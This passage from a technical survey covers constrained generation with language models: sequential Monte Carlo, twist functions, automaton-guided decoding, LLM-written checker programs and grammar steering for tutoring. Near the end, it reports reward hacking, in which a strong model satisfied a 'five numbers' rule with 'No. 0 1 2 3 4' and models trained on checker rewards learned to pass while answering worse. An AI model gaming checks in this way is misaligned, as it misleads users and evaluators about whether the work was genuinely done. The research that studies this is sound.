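|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive twist learning | 1.07 | 0.47 | 8.87 |
| Twist trained for consistency between steps | 1.42 | 0.81 | 14.96 |
| Twist trained to tell target prefixes from ordinary ones (SIXO) | 1.98 | 0.59 | 7.43 |
| Twist trained to predict the final verdict (FUDGE) | 2.00 | 0.77 | 19.85 |
| Proposal fitted to target samples (DPG) | 1.12 | 0.57 | 4.90 |
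| Proposal trained by reinforcement learning (PPO) | 1.32 | 0.87 | 14.07 |

Contrastive learning was the best method for training a twist function on the first two tasks, but DPG, which trains the proposal directly, was almost as good there and clearly better on infilling. Zhao and colleagues recommend DPG when exact samples are available. The infilling divergences are large, and the effect is visible in the generated texts. One story from the contrastive method read "Mia liked to others and make them feel safe", while in DPG's version she helped others.

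Training each method took up to nine hours on one GPU for infilling and usually no more than four for the other tasks, even though the models were small and the texts had at most 20 tokens. In the experiment with the 99% threshold, training took 5,000 updates with 1,000 samples each, or 5 million samples in total. Rejection sampling would need about that many drafts to produce a few dozen valid texts, so training is worthwhile only for someone who wants many more.

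Each new rule normally requires training a new network. The infilling network was an exception because it took the fixed passage as an input, so one training run covered every passage, but infilling was also the task with the worst results. *Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends the approach to diffusion models, training twist functions where the usual alternative is compute-intensive repeated sampling.

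### When valid texts are very rare

Kim, Nam and Lee (2025), in *Improving Constrained Generation in Language Models via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, address the problem of batches without useful positive examples. They used the same story model and raised the classifier's toxicity probability to the tenth power, so that only very toxic stories kept much weight. Rejection sampling accepted 0.06% of drafts.

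To solve this, they move the model towards the target in stages. They train a twist function, generate stories with it, and fine-tune the model on those stories. The fine-tuned model generates toxic stories more often, so there are more examples for training the next twist function. To keep the original target, they multiply each story's score by the original model's probability for it and divide by the new model's. After two rounds, the sampler's stories were more toxic and closer to the target's average, even with few particles.

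The divergence from the target to the proposal fell much less, from 7.97 nats to 7.03 after one round and 7.02 after two. The paper's other figures suggest that even the final value is poor. For a graded score, the divergence from the target to the unmodified model is the average log score over texts from the target, minus $\log Z$. With an acceptance rate of 0.06% and an average toxicity of 0.91, this is at most about 6.5 nats. If both measurements used stories of the same length, the unmodified model was closer to the target by this measure than any of the trained proposals. The trained samplers may have concentrated on some kinds of toxic story and neglected others.

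### Making sure the text can end in time

Instead of training a predictor for each rule, one can use a simpler model to calculate whether an unfinished text can still satisfy the rule. Part of this calculation is useful even without probabilities, because it prevents the incomplete outputs that ordinary masking can leave at the length limit.

Dang and colleagues fix this with globally constrained decoding (GCD), which permits a token only if a valid text can still end within the limit. The rule has to be a finite automaton that reads tokens. Some of its states are accepting, meaning that the text may validly end there. The method has a backward pass, which runs once before generation, and a forward pass, which runs at every token:

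1. In the backward pass, the program works out which states can still reach an accepting state, for every possible number of remaining tokens. With no tokens left, only the accepting states qualify. With $k$ left, a state qualifies if some token leads from it to a state that qualifies with $k-1$ left.
2. In the forward pass, the program keeps track of the automaton's current state and finds the state to which each token in the vocabulary would lead.
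3. The program permits a token only if it leads to a state that qualifies with the number of tokens that would then remain.

(The program pads shorter texts to the full length, so a text may also end early.)

In the three-bit example, suppose the model has written 00. An ordinary mask that ignores the length limit would permit another 0, since a 1 could still come later. GCD forbids it because the text would reach three bits without containing a 1.

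Both passes consist of matrix operations that a GPU can run for the whole vocabulary at once. In a test with Llama 3.1 8B, GCD took 1.86 milliseconds per token, compared with 1.83 for ordinary masking and 1.69 for unconstrained generation.

GCD also works with nondeterministic automata, which can be in several states at once and are sometimes far smaller than equivalent deterministic ones. Dang and colleagues describe a function with parameters $x_1$ to $x_n$ and $y_1$ to $y_n$, whose calls must include at least one matching pair. A deterministic automaton has to record which of the $2^n$ possible sets of $x$ parameters has appeared. A nondeterministic one can track each pair separately, so its size is only proportional to $n$. For their SQL grammar, the nondeterministic automaton had about 32,000 states, while their attempt to build the deterministic one ran out of memory.

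### Multiplying the automaton by a hidden Markov model

GCD still treats a token that allows only one absurd valid ending the same as a token that allows many natural ones. Telling them apart requires probabilities, which a hidden Markov model can supply. At each step, this model generates a token and moves to its next hidden state, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. It has a fixed number of these states. It generates much worse text than a language model, but its simple structure lets a program add up the probabilities of all valid endings step by step.

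GeLaTo (2023) guides a language model towards required keywords using a hidden Markov model trained to imitate the language model. Its successor, Ctrl-G (2024), extends this to any rule that a deterministic automaton can check. Dang and colleagues' version, probabilistic GCD, adds support for nondeterministic automata and uses SMC to correct the hidden Markov model's errors.

The calculation follows pairs of states, one from the hidden Markov model and one from the automaton. For a deterministic automaton, let $r_k(h, s)$ be the probability that the text will be valid when the hidden state is $h$, the automaton is in state $s$ and $k$ tokens remain. With no tokens left, $r_0(h,s)$ is 1 if $s$ is accepting and 0 otherwise. The other values follow from

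$$r_k(h, s) = \sum_{v} B(h, v) \sum_{h'} A(h, h')\, r_{k-1}(h', s_v)$$

Here $B(h,v)$ is the probability that state $h$ emits token $v$, $A(h,h')$ is the probability of moving from $h$ to $h'$, and $s_v$ is the automaton's state after reading $v$. This is GCD's backward pass with probabilities instead of yes-or-no values.

For the three random bits, a hidden Markov model with a single state is enough, since each bit is a coin toss. With two bits left, $r_2$ is 1/2 if no 1 has appeared and 1/4 if one has, which are exactly the values of the ideal twist function. For a real language model, the probabilities are computed from a hidden Markov model that imitates it, so they only approximate the ideal values.

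At each step, the program combines the language model's next-token probabilities with those that the hidden Markov model gives under the constraint:

$$q(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \propto p(x_t \mid x_{<t})^{\lambda}\; p_{\text{HMM}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}, \text{valid})^{1-\lambda}$$

The user tunes $\lambda$, which sets how much weight each model gets. The hidden Markov model's estimate of future validity can also serve as the twist function. On a test where GPT-2 Large had to write sentences containing given concepts, using the estimate in both the proposal and the twist function worked better than using it only in the proposal.

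The main test used 1,000 function calls, each with its own schema and a limit of 128 tokens. A call was correct if it named the right function with the right arguments. The table shows the results for JSON with Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | Valid, 16 particles | Correct, 2 particles | Correct, 16 particles | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 95.4% | 68.2% | 69.7% | 1.83 ms |
| Probabilistic GCD, 1,024 hidden states | 100% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 5.26 ms |
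| Probabilistic GCD, 16,384 hidden states | 100% | 69.2% | 71.6% | 17.30 ms |

Plain GCD also produced valid output every time. Ordinary masking failed in nearly 5% of cases even with 16 particles, so length limits do cause failures, and GCD prevents them with almost no overhead. Developers of masking tools have good reason to adopt GCD where the format can be expressed as a finite automaton.

The probabilistic version is harder to justify on this task, because it made another 4.6% of the calls valid but only another 1.9% correct. Many of the calls that ran out of space under masking were probably wrong already, and a mask can close the brackets in time without improving the call's contents. More particles could not have raised accuracy much, because the methods were already approaching the results of rejection sampling. The remaining errors come from the model's choice of function and arguments.

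It also takes 3 to 10 times as long per token as generation without a constraint. With the larger hidden Markov model, four particles scored 70.5%, more than masking with 16. But if time grows in proportion to the number of particles, using four with this model takes more than twice as long as masking with 16. The smaller hidden Markov model takes less than a third of the time and is nearly as accurate with 16 particles, so it is usually the better choice.

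Dang and colleagues found gains of similar size on database queries. With eight particles, accuracy on 500 questions was 67.2% with masking, 69.0% with GCD and 69.1% with probabilistic GCD. A two-point difference on 500 questions could easily be due to chance. With a single particle, probabilistic GCD did worst, at 56.2% against 59.8% for masking, because nothing corrected the hidden Markov model's errors.

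Sampling two million texts from the language model took about two GPU-hours, and fitting the hidden Markov model took up to three more. Unlike a learned twist function, the fitted model works for many rules, since a new rule changes only the automaton. Dang and colleagues used one hidden Markov model for all the function schemas in the test but trained a separate one for database queries.

### Revising a draft with a model of its neighbourhood

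An even simpler model treats the tokens of a text as independent of one another. It would be useless for writing, but it can describe small changes to an existing draft. Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2024), in *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling*, use it in a method called Gen-C:

1. The language model writes a complete draft without constraints.
2. For each position, the program computes how likely every token would be there if the rest of the draft stayed the same.
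3. The program treats these positions as independent and draws a new text from the combinations that satisfy the rule.
4. It repeats this for several drafts, gives each new text an importance weight to correct for the approximation, and picks one in proportion to the weights.

The third step is possible because the program first converts the rule into a circuit of AND and OR gates. When positions are independent, it can compute the total probability of all valid texts by multiplying at the AND gates and adding at the OR gates. Every output is valid, and the distribution of outputs approaches the target distribution as the number of drafts grows.

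With Gen-C, Llama 3 8B solved every Sudoku in a test where each puzzle had ten missing numbers, while GPT-4o mini solved 44.9%. But a proper Sudoku has only one solution, so enforcing the rules leaves only one valid text, and the result doesn't show that the model's probabilities were useful. A test on finding the path with the lowest total weight across a map is more informative, because few of the many valid paths have the lowest weight. In that test, which used a small neural network rather than a language model, Gen-C raised the share of valid paths from 76.6% to 100% and the share of lowest-weight paths from 62.0% to 78.1%.

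Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck also used Gen-C to ban a list of offensive words from Llama 3 8B's output. They measured how many prompts led to at least one continuation that Perspective API, an online service that rates text, classed as toxic. The share was 14.3% without a constraint, 12.5% when a mask blocked the words and 11.0% with Gen-C. A list of banned words can't catch insults phrased in ordinary words, and the share with Gen-C was still more than three quarters of the share without a constraint.

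### Rules that only a classifier can judge

A neural classifier can score a whole text for toxicity, but it is hard to use during generation. Unlike an automaton, it has no states that a program could track, and its score for half a sentence may mean little. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (Ahmed, Belem and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea behind Gen-C to such classifiers. Its method, SConE, estimates the ideal twist function for each of the ten most likely next tokens without training a network.

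For each of these tokens, a small model that fills in blanks quickly drafts a rough continuation $s$. The classifier scores this draft, giving $\phi(s)$. The program also computes the gradient, which shows how the score would change if the draft's words changed slightly. Classifiers represent words as lists of numbers called embeddings, so the program can average the embeddings of all texts similar to the draft and estimate their average score as

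$$\phi(s) + \nabla\phi(s) \cdot \big(\bar{e} - e(s)\big)$$

where $e(s)$ is the draft's average embedding and $\bar{e}$ is the average over similar texts. It then multiplies each token's probability by a factor that grows with this estimate. One draft thus stands in for many, but only as far as the classifier behaves like a straight line near it. SConE has no importance weights to correct its errors and does not guarantee a passing score.

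Ahmed and colleagues tested SConE with Llama 3.2 1B on 400 prompts, half of them toxic, and generated ten continuations of each. Without control, 37.25% of the prompts led to at least one toxic continuation. Choosing the least toxic of ten drafts for each continuation reduced this to 2.75%, and SConE reduced it to 0.25%, or one prompt. The text became slightly less fluent, as its perplexity (a measure of how unexpected the words are), measured with a larger model, rose from 12.2 to 14.9.

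The same classifier steered the model and scored the results, so the 0.25% shows only that SConE is very good at producing text that passes that classifier. Because SConE follows the classifier's gradient, it may even favour texts that the classifier misclassifies. Scoring the output with a different classifier, or having people judge it, would show how much of the improvement is real.

Such misjudgments appear in the work on twist functions. In one story from Zhao and colleagues, a girl gets her thumb stuck in her shoe and has to go to the hospital. The classifier rated it about 88% likely to be toxic, probably because of words such as "suck" and "hurt". A story in the paper by Kim, Nam and Lee, about a cat that likes to spray water with her tail, scored 0.94. They note that the classifier often responds to keywords rather than to the meaning of the sentence. This doesn't affect their comparison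 of samplers, because they define toxicity by the classifier's score.

A perfect sampler would not remove the classifier's errors. Suppose one in 10,000 of a model's stories is toxic, and the classifier catches all of these but also flags one harmless story in 1,000. If a sampler draws exactly from the model's distribution over flagged stories, about 91% of its output will be harmless. Filtering out toxicity is less sensitive to such errors. If 20% of a model's drafts are toxic and the classifier misses a tenth of them but never flags a harmless one, exact enforcement lowers the toxic share of the output to 2.4%, and lowering it further would require a better classifier.

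## Language models that write the constraint programs

The methods described so far all need a checker, which someone has to write. A programmer can turn "exactly 18 words" into code in a minute, but can't do this for every request to a service with millions of users. Language models write code well, so a model could write the checker, even for a rule it often breaks in its own text.

### Turning a sentence into a checker

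Chen, Babikian and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Satisfiability Checking of String Requirements by Consistent Data and Checker Generation*, tested how well four models write checkers for rules about short strings such as email addresses, dates and file paths. For the rule that an address must contain exactly one "@", a correct Python checker is a single line, `return s.count("@") == 1`. The researchers ran each checker on ten strings, five that obeyed the rule and five that broke it. Every Python checker by GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 classified all ten correctly, as did at least 98% of those by Llama 3.1 8B. When the models had to write logical formulas for an automatic solver instead, Llama's success rate fell below 20%, so it helps to let a model use a language it knows well.

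These rules are common programming exercises, and ten strings can't expose every mistake. Harder translations go wrong more often. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tested systems that translate mathematical statements into Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. One agent's output compiled 87.2% of the time but had the right meaning only 57.7% of the time. Newer models seem to make fewer of these errors, but code that runs is still weak evidence of a correct translation.

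A checker can accept texts that break the user's rule or reject texts that follow it. For example, if a text must contain the word "rain", a case-sensitive search for those four letters accepts a text that contains only "training" and rejects one that contains only "Rain". *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) calls a translation sound if it accepts nothing the user would reject, and complete if it accepts everything the user would accept. No program can fully test for either property, because only the user knows what the rule was supposed to mean. A reader may notice a bad text that an unsound checker let through, but the user never learns about the good texts that an incomplete checker removed.

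### A planner and its followers

A checker alone supports only rejection sampling. To use SMC well, the program also has to divide the task into steps and choose a proposal. Grand, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Steering Language Models*, had a model write this part too. Their system, DisCIPL, uses a capable model as the planner and a small one as the follower:

1. The planner reads the request, a tutorial on the LLaMPPL library and some example programs, and writes a program for the task.
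2. The library runs the program under SMC, with the follower generating the text of every particle.
3. If the program crashes or runs out of time, the planner receives the error message and writes a new version. It gets three attempts in total.

One task is to write a sentence of exactly 18 words in which the 4th, 8th and 11th are "Glasgow", "in" and "and". The program lets the follower write three words freely and then forces "Glasgow", which ends the first step. The next two steps do the same for "in" and "and", and the last step continues to the 18th word. Every particle therefore has the required words in the right places, and the weights are needed only to favor the particles that read naturally. As with infilling, a forced word that fits badly lowers the particle's weight, so resampling tends to keep "The students at Glasgow" and drop "The big brown Glasgow".

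The planner's programs have four main parts:

- `step` extends the text by one unit, such as a word, a line or a sentence.
- `hint` adds a note to the follower's prompt during generation, for example how many characters are left.
- `check` tests the finished text.
- The prior prompt describes the task without its special rules, for example "Write a sentence that is grammatically correct and makes sense."

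The prior prompt determines the target distribution. The follower draws tokens from a proposal whose prompt contains the full task and the hints, so each token's importance weight is

$$\frac{p(x_t \mid \text{prior prompt}, x_{<t})}{p(x_t \mid \text{task prompt}, x_{<t})}$$

The rules thus help the follower find candidates, while the weights favour text that would have seemed normal without them.

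### Results against larger models

Grand and colleagues used GPT-4o as the planner and Llama 3.2 1B as the follower. They tested nine task types from COLLIE, a benchmark of rules about sentences and paragraphs, and four puzzles of their own: an eight-line poem with eight words per line, a grant proposal with banned words, a list of ingredients within a budget, and a travel itinerary. They wrote an example program by hand for each task type, but hid the example for the type being tested. SMC used 32 particles for sentences, 8 for paragraphs and 16 for puzzles. The table shows how often the output obeyed every rule.

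| Method | Sentences | Paragraphs | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B alone | 4% | 60% | 8% |
| GPT-4o alone | 24% | 87% | 25% |
| o1, a reasoning model | 95% | 99% | 82% |
| DisCIPL with rejection sampling | 11% | 79% | 25% |
| DisCIPL with SMC | 81% | 88% | 42% |
| The same, with the hidden example shown | 94% | 89% | 70% |

On sentence tasks, the small model did far better when guided by a program GPT-4o had written than GPT-4o did alone. For instance, when asked for a sentence with a required number of characters, GPT-4o succeeded only 7% of the time, while DisCIPL succeeded 84% of the time, the same as o1. The checkers GPT-4o wrote were usually right, but using them for rejection sampling rarely helped on sentences, because the small model almost never wrote a valid draft to accept.

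DisCIPL's result on paragraphs is weaker than it looks. The published averages match the separate scores only if each task type is weighted in inverse proportion to its number of prompts, which gives more than half the weight to one type with 9 of the 303 paragraph prompts. If all five types are weighted equally, DisCIPL scores 69% and GPT-4o 80%. On sentences, DisCIPL still leads with equal weights, 76% to 32%.

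DisCIPL also had 32 particles for each sentence, while the figure for GPT-4o is the success rate of a single draft. A fairer comparison would let GPT-4o write 32 drafts and filter them with its own checker. If each draft had an independent 7% chance of being the right length, at least one would pass about 90% of the time, but this would take much more computation than running a small model. *Enabling small language models to solve complex reasoning tasks*, an MIT EECS article and so from the researchers' own university, reports that DisCIPL cost 80.2% less than o1 and that its followers are 1,000 to 10,000 times cheaper per token than comparable reasoning models.

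DisCIPL's sentences were also less coherent than o1's. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4o mini rated them 5.7 and o1's 7.7. GPT-4o's sentences scored 9.1, but most of them broke the rules. Resampling did improve DisCIPL's coherence. Without it, the score fell to 5.3 on sentences and from 7.5 to 6.3 on paragraphs, although compliance on sentences rose slightly, to 87%. This makes sense because a program like the one for "Glasgow" already guarantees that the text follows the rule, so resampling can only improve the wording.

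Steering was the wrong approach for some tasks. When a sentence only had to contain three given words, GPT-4o succeeded 96% of the time, rejection sampling with the same follower as DisCIPL 78%, and DisCIPL 53%. The planner tended to make each step a single word. A particle that has just written a required word such as "rising" is then often dropped in favor of particles that wrote a more ordinary word, because the prior prompt doesn't mention the required words. Using more than eight particles made this worse. Steps that continue until the next required word avoid the problem, but the planner often chose single words even after seeing an example with the longer steps.

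### When the program is wrong

The gap between the last two rows of the table roughly measures how much bad programs lower scores. It is 13 points for sentences and 28 for puzzles, which were less like the examples.

Some of these programs failed to run. Error messages let the planner fix about half of the initial errors, but after three attempts 2% to 6% of the COLLIE runs and 18% of the puzzle runs still ended in an error. Most errors came from faulty masks or timeouts. For example, one mask might require a punctuation mark while another forbids punctuation, which leaves no token to choose. Timeouts usually came from infinite loops.

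Other programs ran but produced the wrong text. One was meant to write a sentence of exactly 102 characters, but it used a mask to stop at the 102nd character and then added a full stop, so the sentence had 103. Another had to end five sentences with given words, including "Oxford". It converted each new word to lower case before comparing it with the list, so "oxford" never matched "Oxford". The follower finished the first two sentences correctly, then kept adding words to the third until it reached the token limit.

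SMC enforces a mistaken program as strictly as a correct one. More particles would not have removed the extra character, since every particle followed the same instructions. The first program never crashed, so the planner received no error message. Grand and colleagues suggest also showing the planner the finished texts, which would probably help it catch bugs this obvious.

Another option is to test the program before using it. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) describes a method that translates a rule into a formula, the formula back into words, and those words into a second formula. If the two formulas disagree, the meaning probably changed in translation. Rules that failed this test had drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as far in meaning as rules that passed. The test can miss a misunderstanding that persists through all three translations. *Before the Model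 Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends fuzzing the checker to find bad inputs that it accepts. The paper addresses training, where a model learns to exploit such gaps. A sampler doesn't learn to exploit them, but if the rule is hard to satisfy and the wrongly accepted outputs are easy to produce, most of its output will still break the rule.

Chen and colleagues also warn that a wrong text may pass a wrong checker. This seems most likely when the same model writes both, because it may misread the request the same way twice. Showing the user a few texts that the checker accepts and a few that it rejects would help, since only the user knows what the rule means.

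### Grammar for language learners

In *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo*, McCurdy, Hoover Vigly and colleagues applied these ideas to language tutoring. A tutor might want a chatbot to use a particular construction, such as "enjoy" followed by a verb ending in "-ing", so that the student sees it in conversation. Large models usually do this when asked, but small ones that could run on a student's own device often don't.

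The researchers wrote potentials for GenLM Control, the library described earlier. While the model writes, a quick search raises a particle's score if it finds a word like "enjoy". When the text is finished, a slower program analyses the grammar to check that the right kind of verb depends on "enjoy". The system always outputs the particle with the highest weight, so its outputs don't follow the target distribution, though this hardly matters for a tutor.

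In the first experiment, the researchers wrote the programs for five constructions themselves and tested each in 25 short conversations. With a detailed prompt, Qwen 2 0.5B used the target construction 58% of the time with one particle and 98% with eight. An earlier study had reported 96% for Llama 3.3 70B, which is 140 times larger. Steering made little difference to Llama 3.1 8B, which was already near the maximum with the same prompt.

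The researchers then added a second potential that allowed only about 3,400 word forms suitable for beginners. With four particles, the small model's score fell from 95% to 85%. Using eight particles took more computation but brought the score back up to 94%.

Much of this improvement does not depend on guidance during writing. McCurdy and colleagues report similar trends for SMC and for rejection sampling, which used only the final grammar check. With the same small model and detailed prompt, rejection sampling rose from 36.0% with one draft to 82.4% with eight and 91.2% with 32. SMC reached 98% with eight particles, but this may not be comparable with the 82.4% for rejection sampling. With one particle there is nothing to resample, so the two methods should do equally well, yet SMC scored 58% and rejection sampling 36%. This is probably because the researchers counted a run of rejection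 sampling as a failure whenever the checker rejected every draft, even if a judge would have accepted one of them. Some of the 16-point gap at eight particles could have the same cause.

### Programs for 29 constructions, then for 1,218

In the second experiment, GPT-5.4 wrote the programs. It tested each program by using it to steer Llama 3.1 8B and checking whether the output contained the construction, and it could revise the program up to five times. The task was to continue a dialogue using one to six constructions at once from a set of 29.

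| Particles | One construction | Three | Six | Average of all settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 48.0% | 38.2% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 82.5% | 64.3% | 66.7% | 71.6% |
| 32 | 86.6% | 74.3% | 68.2% | 78.1% |

The best earlier methods, which needed a trained classifier for every construction, averaged about 69% with the same judge. The percentages are the share of required constructions that appeared. A text with four of its six required constructions scores 67% even though it fails the hard constraint, so the share of texts that met every requirement must have been lower.

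A script corrected common coding errors in all the programs. After seeing low scores in early runs, the researchers also rewrote the programs for eight constructions by hand, more than a quarter of the set. Since they chose which programs to fix by looking at results on the task, 78.1% is probably somewhat higher than a user would get from new, unrepaired programs.

GPT-5-nano, a language model, did most of the judging. A second model agreed with it on 94.5% of the texts from the first experiment. Human raters checked 99 texts from the first two experiments and found the same improvement with more particles, but they were stricter than GPT-5-nano. In texts with six required constructions and 32 particles, they found 60.1% of the constructions, while GPT-5-nano found 66.7%. That comparison used only three texts, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

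The judge and the checkers test only for the construction, so some accepted texts are bad examples for a student. One includes "I never thought he would get caught, didn't he?" The sentence ends with a negative question, as required, but the question doesn't fit the rest of it.

In the third experiment, GPT-5.4 wrote programs for all 1,222 constructions in the English Grammar Profile, which sorts grammar by level from A1 (beginner) to C2 (highly proficient). All but four were usable after the same automatic corrections. McCurdy and colleagues then compared Llama 3.1 8B, steered with 16 particles, against GPT-5.4 and the older GPT-4o mini, which they simply asked once. The table shows four of the six levels.

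| Method | A1 | B2 | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, asked once | 84.1% | 69.5% | 77.3% | 73.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, programs by GPT-4o mini | 86.0% | 70.0% | 79.0% | 65.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, programs by GPT-5.4 | 88.7% | 72.2% | 80.1% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.4, asked once | 95.4% | 96.6% | 93.8% | 95.8% |

GPT-5.4 reached about 94% to 97% without steering, while the steered model reached about 72% to 89%. Anyone who can call GPT-5.4 for every reply is therefore better off using it directly, perhaps running a checker on the answer and asking again if it fails. Steering is most useful when a model is weak at the task but there is a good reason to use it, such as cost, privacy or a poor internet connection. A large model can then write the programs once, and the small model can use them offline. With eight particles, the half-billion-parameter model needed about 3 gigabytes of ordinary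 memory and no GPU. With 32 particles, the eight-billion-parameter model wrote only 60 words a minute, slower than the 70 to 90 that a language learner typically reads.

The quality of the programs explains part of the gap. At C2, the same small model scored 8.7 points higher with programs written by GPT-5.4 than with programs written by GPT-4o mini. The rest could come from errors in the programs or from the small model's limits, and the experiment can't separate the two.

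### What a correct checker leaves out

A text can also pass a correct checker and still miss what the user wanted. In the ingredients puzzle, the program rejects any list whose prices add up to more than the budget. But the model makes up the prices, so it can stay within the budget by writing lower ones.

In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in strong models that nobody was steering. One IFBench prompt required an answer with exactly five numbers. DeepSeek V4 Pro replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which earns full marks. Judges rated the quality of this answer 2 out of 10, compared with 9.3 for the model's answer to the same question without the rule. Among the leading models they tested, those with higher IFBench scores tended to give worse answers, so some of the recent progress on that benchmark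 may be less useful than it seems.

Training on checkers can cause this, as Pyatkin and colleagues had found. When Yoon and colleagues rewarded small models only for passing, average compliance on IFBench rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, but answer quality fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. They explain this with the formula that defines the target distribution. A good answer should pass the checker and also be a likely reply to the request alone, and the reward covered only the first condition. They then added a bonus for answers about as likely as the model's original replies. They capped the bonus because rewarding likelihood without a limit had led to repetitive text. With the bonus, compliance rose only to 34.6%, but quality was 4.6.

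Sampling from the target distribution covers the second part automatically, provided that $p$ is the model's distribution given the request. In DisCIPL, the prior prompt determines whether this condition holds. The prompt "Write an ingredients list for chocolate chip brownies" keeps the request and leaves out only the rules, so a list unrelated to brownies gets a low weight. If the planner wrote "Write a list" instead, the weights would no longer favour brownies, and the checker wouldn't detect the problem.

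## Where particle sampling fails, in theory and in measurement

Even with a correct checker and a well-chosen target distribution, a sampler may not get close to the target. SMC approaches it as the number of particles grows, but most users can run only a few dozen. Some theorems show that no efficient method works for every model and rule, and others estimate how many samples a given method needs. Experiments have also found that resampling can discard prefixes that would have turned out well.

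### Why a simple rule can be hard to enforce exactly

To sample exactly from the target one token at a time, a program needs the probability that each prefix will lead to a valid text. Pachet and Roy (2026) proved in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* that computing this kind of probability exactly is #P-hard in general, even if the rule only fixes the length of the text. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in #P, a class of counting problems such as finding how many solutions a logic puzzle has.

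The proof turns a logical formula into a language model. If the formula has $m$ true-or-false variables, the model writes $m$ random bits, one for each variable. If these values make the formula true, the model ends the text immediately. Otherwise it writes one more token before ending. For example, three of the eight settings satisfy "(A or B) and not C", so this model stops right after the third bit with probability 3/8. In general, the probability is the number of solutions divided by $2^m$, so computing it would also give the number of solutions. Yet every next-token probability is easy to compute, because the model only tests the one setting it has written.

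A finite automaton can check this rule by counting tokens. The difficulty comes from the model, whose last step depends on the whole prefix in a complicated way. Unlike a hidden Markov model, a language model has no fixed set of states that summarises the prefix.

Some rules, such as a fixed opening, are easy to enforce for any model, but a fixed ending is hard in general, so exact infilling is too. Pachet and Roy use the same construction to show that finding the most probable text is NP-hard, because a text that encodes a solution is twice as probable as any other. Beam search therefore can't be both fast and guaranteed to find the most probable text.

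These results concern exact answers in the worst case. For any model, 10,000 unconstrained samples are enough to estimate $Z$ to within about one percentage point, but an error that size makes the estimate of little use when $Z$ is tiny. If the formula has 50 variables and one solution, $Z$ is $2^{-50}$, and a prefix checker that only counts tokens gives SMC no guidance before the last bit.

Pachet and Roy suggest that this hardness explains why language models often miss a required syllable count by one. That seems doubtful, because twelve-syllable lines are not rare and a program could probably find one by checking a few drafts.

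### Training a proposal and then rejecting

Kim and colleagues prove that, if P ≠ NP, no efficient token-by-token model can represent the target in general. Their remedy, GUARD, trains a model to approximate the target and then discards that model's invalid drafts.

Let $q$ be the trained model, $A$ its acceptance rate, and $q'$ the distribution of the drafts that pass. For every valid text, $q'(x) = q(x)/A$, so

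$$\mathrm{KL}(g \,\|\, q) = \mathrm{KL}(g \,\|\, q') - \log A$$

The first term on the right measures how far the output is from the target, and the second grows with the number of discarded drafts. Neither can be negative, so bringing $q$ closer to the target limits both the bias and the number of discarded drafts.

Kim and colleagues trained $q$ with DPG, which repeatedly samples drafts from the current proposal and makes the valid ones more likely. To avoid a slow start, they began with a model whose prompt asked it to follow the rule. When Gemma-2B had to include the word "amazing", training raised the acceptance rate from 0.0023 to 0.416. For stories with a happy ending, the rate rose from 0.005 to 0.306. The "amazing" texts were nearly as varied as the target's, with a word-overlap score of 0.342 compared with 0.315 for the target.

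Fine-tuning on valid drafts from the original model worked less well. With the same budget of 800,000 drafts, only about 1,800 would contain the word. DPG gets more examples as its proposal improves.

GUARD needs about 2.4 drafts per valid text instead of 435, but its training uses 800,000 drafts. Counting only drafts, the savings exceed those used in training after about 1,850 valid texts. Training therefore makes sense for a rule that a service applies every day, but not for a single request.

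### Texts that are hard to write from left to right

Kim and colleagues' theorem covers models that can compute their next-token probabilities efficiently. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) studies a broader class of models, which only have to draw the next token, without having to compute its probability. Even this class has limits if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, as most cryptographers believe.

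One example is a large number followed by its prime factors. A program can choose the primes first and multiply them, but a model that writes from left to right has to produce the number first and then factor it, which nobody knows how to do efficiently on an ordinary computer. This difficulty is harder to dismiss than a worst-case result, because one-way functions are hard to reverse for typical inputs too.

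Arnon and colleagues also show that a model without private memory can imitate one with $k$ bits of it, with overhead that grows roughly as $2^k$. A few bits therefore help little, but a model that reasons in hidden text before answering has room for a long private note, which could store the factors.

Generating the text in a different order can also remove the difficulty. A model that can insert tokens anywhere could write the factors first and then put their product in front. A constraint program can similarly generate the parts in a convenient order and rearrange them afterwards. For a budget, it could fix the total before choosing the items.

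### How many samples importance sampling needs

Importance sampling draws complete texts from a proposal $q$ and weights them to match the target $g$. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) showed in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that it needs roughly $e^L$ samples, where $L = \mathrm{KL}(g \,\|\, q)$. This is about 150 samples at 5 nats and about 485 million at 20 nats.

Let $\rho(x) = g(x)/q(x)$, and let $\hat{Z}$ be the usual estimate of $Z$ from the average weight. With $e^{L+t}$ samples, the average relative error satisfies

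$$\mathbb{E}\left|\frac{\hat{Z}}{Z} - 1\right| \le e^{-t/4} + 2\sqrt{\Pr_{x \sim g}\left[\log \rho(x) > L + t/2\right]}$$

A matching bound shows that an estimate from only $e^{L-t}$ samples is probably much too low. Both bounds are useful when $\log \rho$ is close to its average $L$ for most texts from the target. Chatterjee and Diaconis find that this is common in large systems.

If a typical text from the target has $\rho$ near $e^L$, the proposal produces such texts only about once in $e^L$ draws. With far fewer draws, the sample probably contains none of them, and its weights add up to too little. With far more draws, typical texts appear many times and their random variation averages out.

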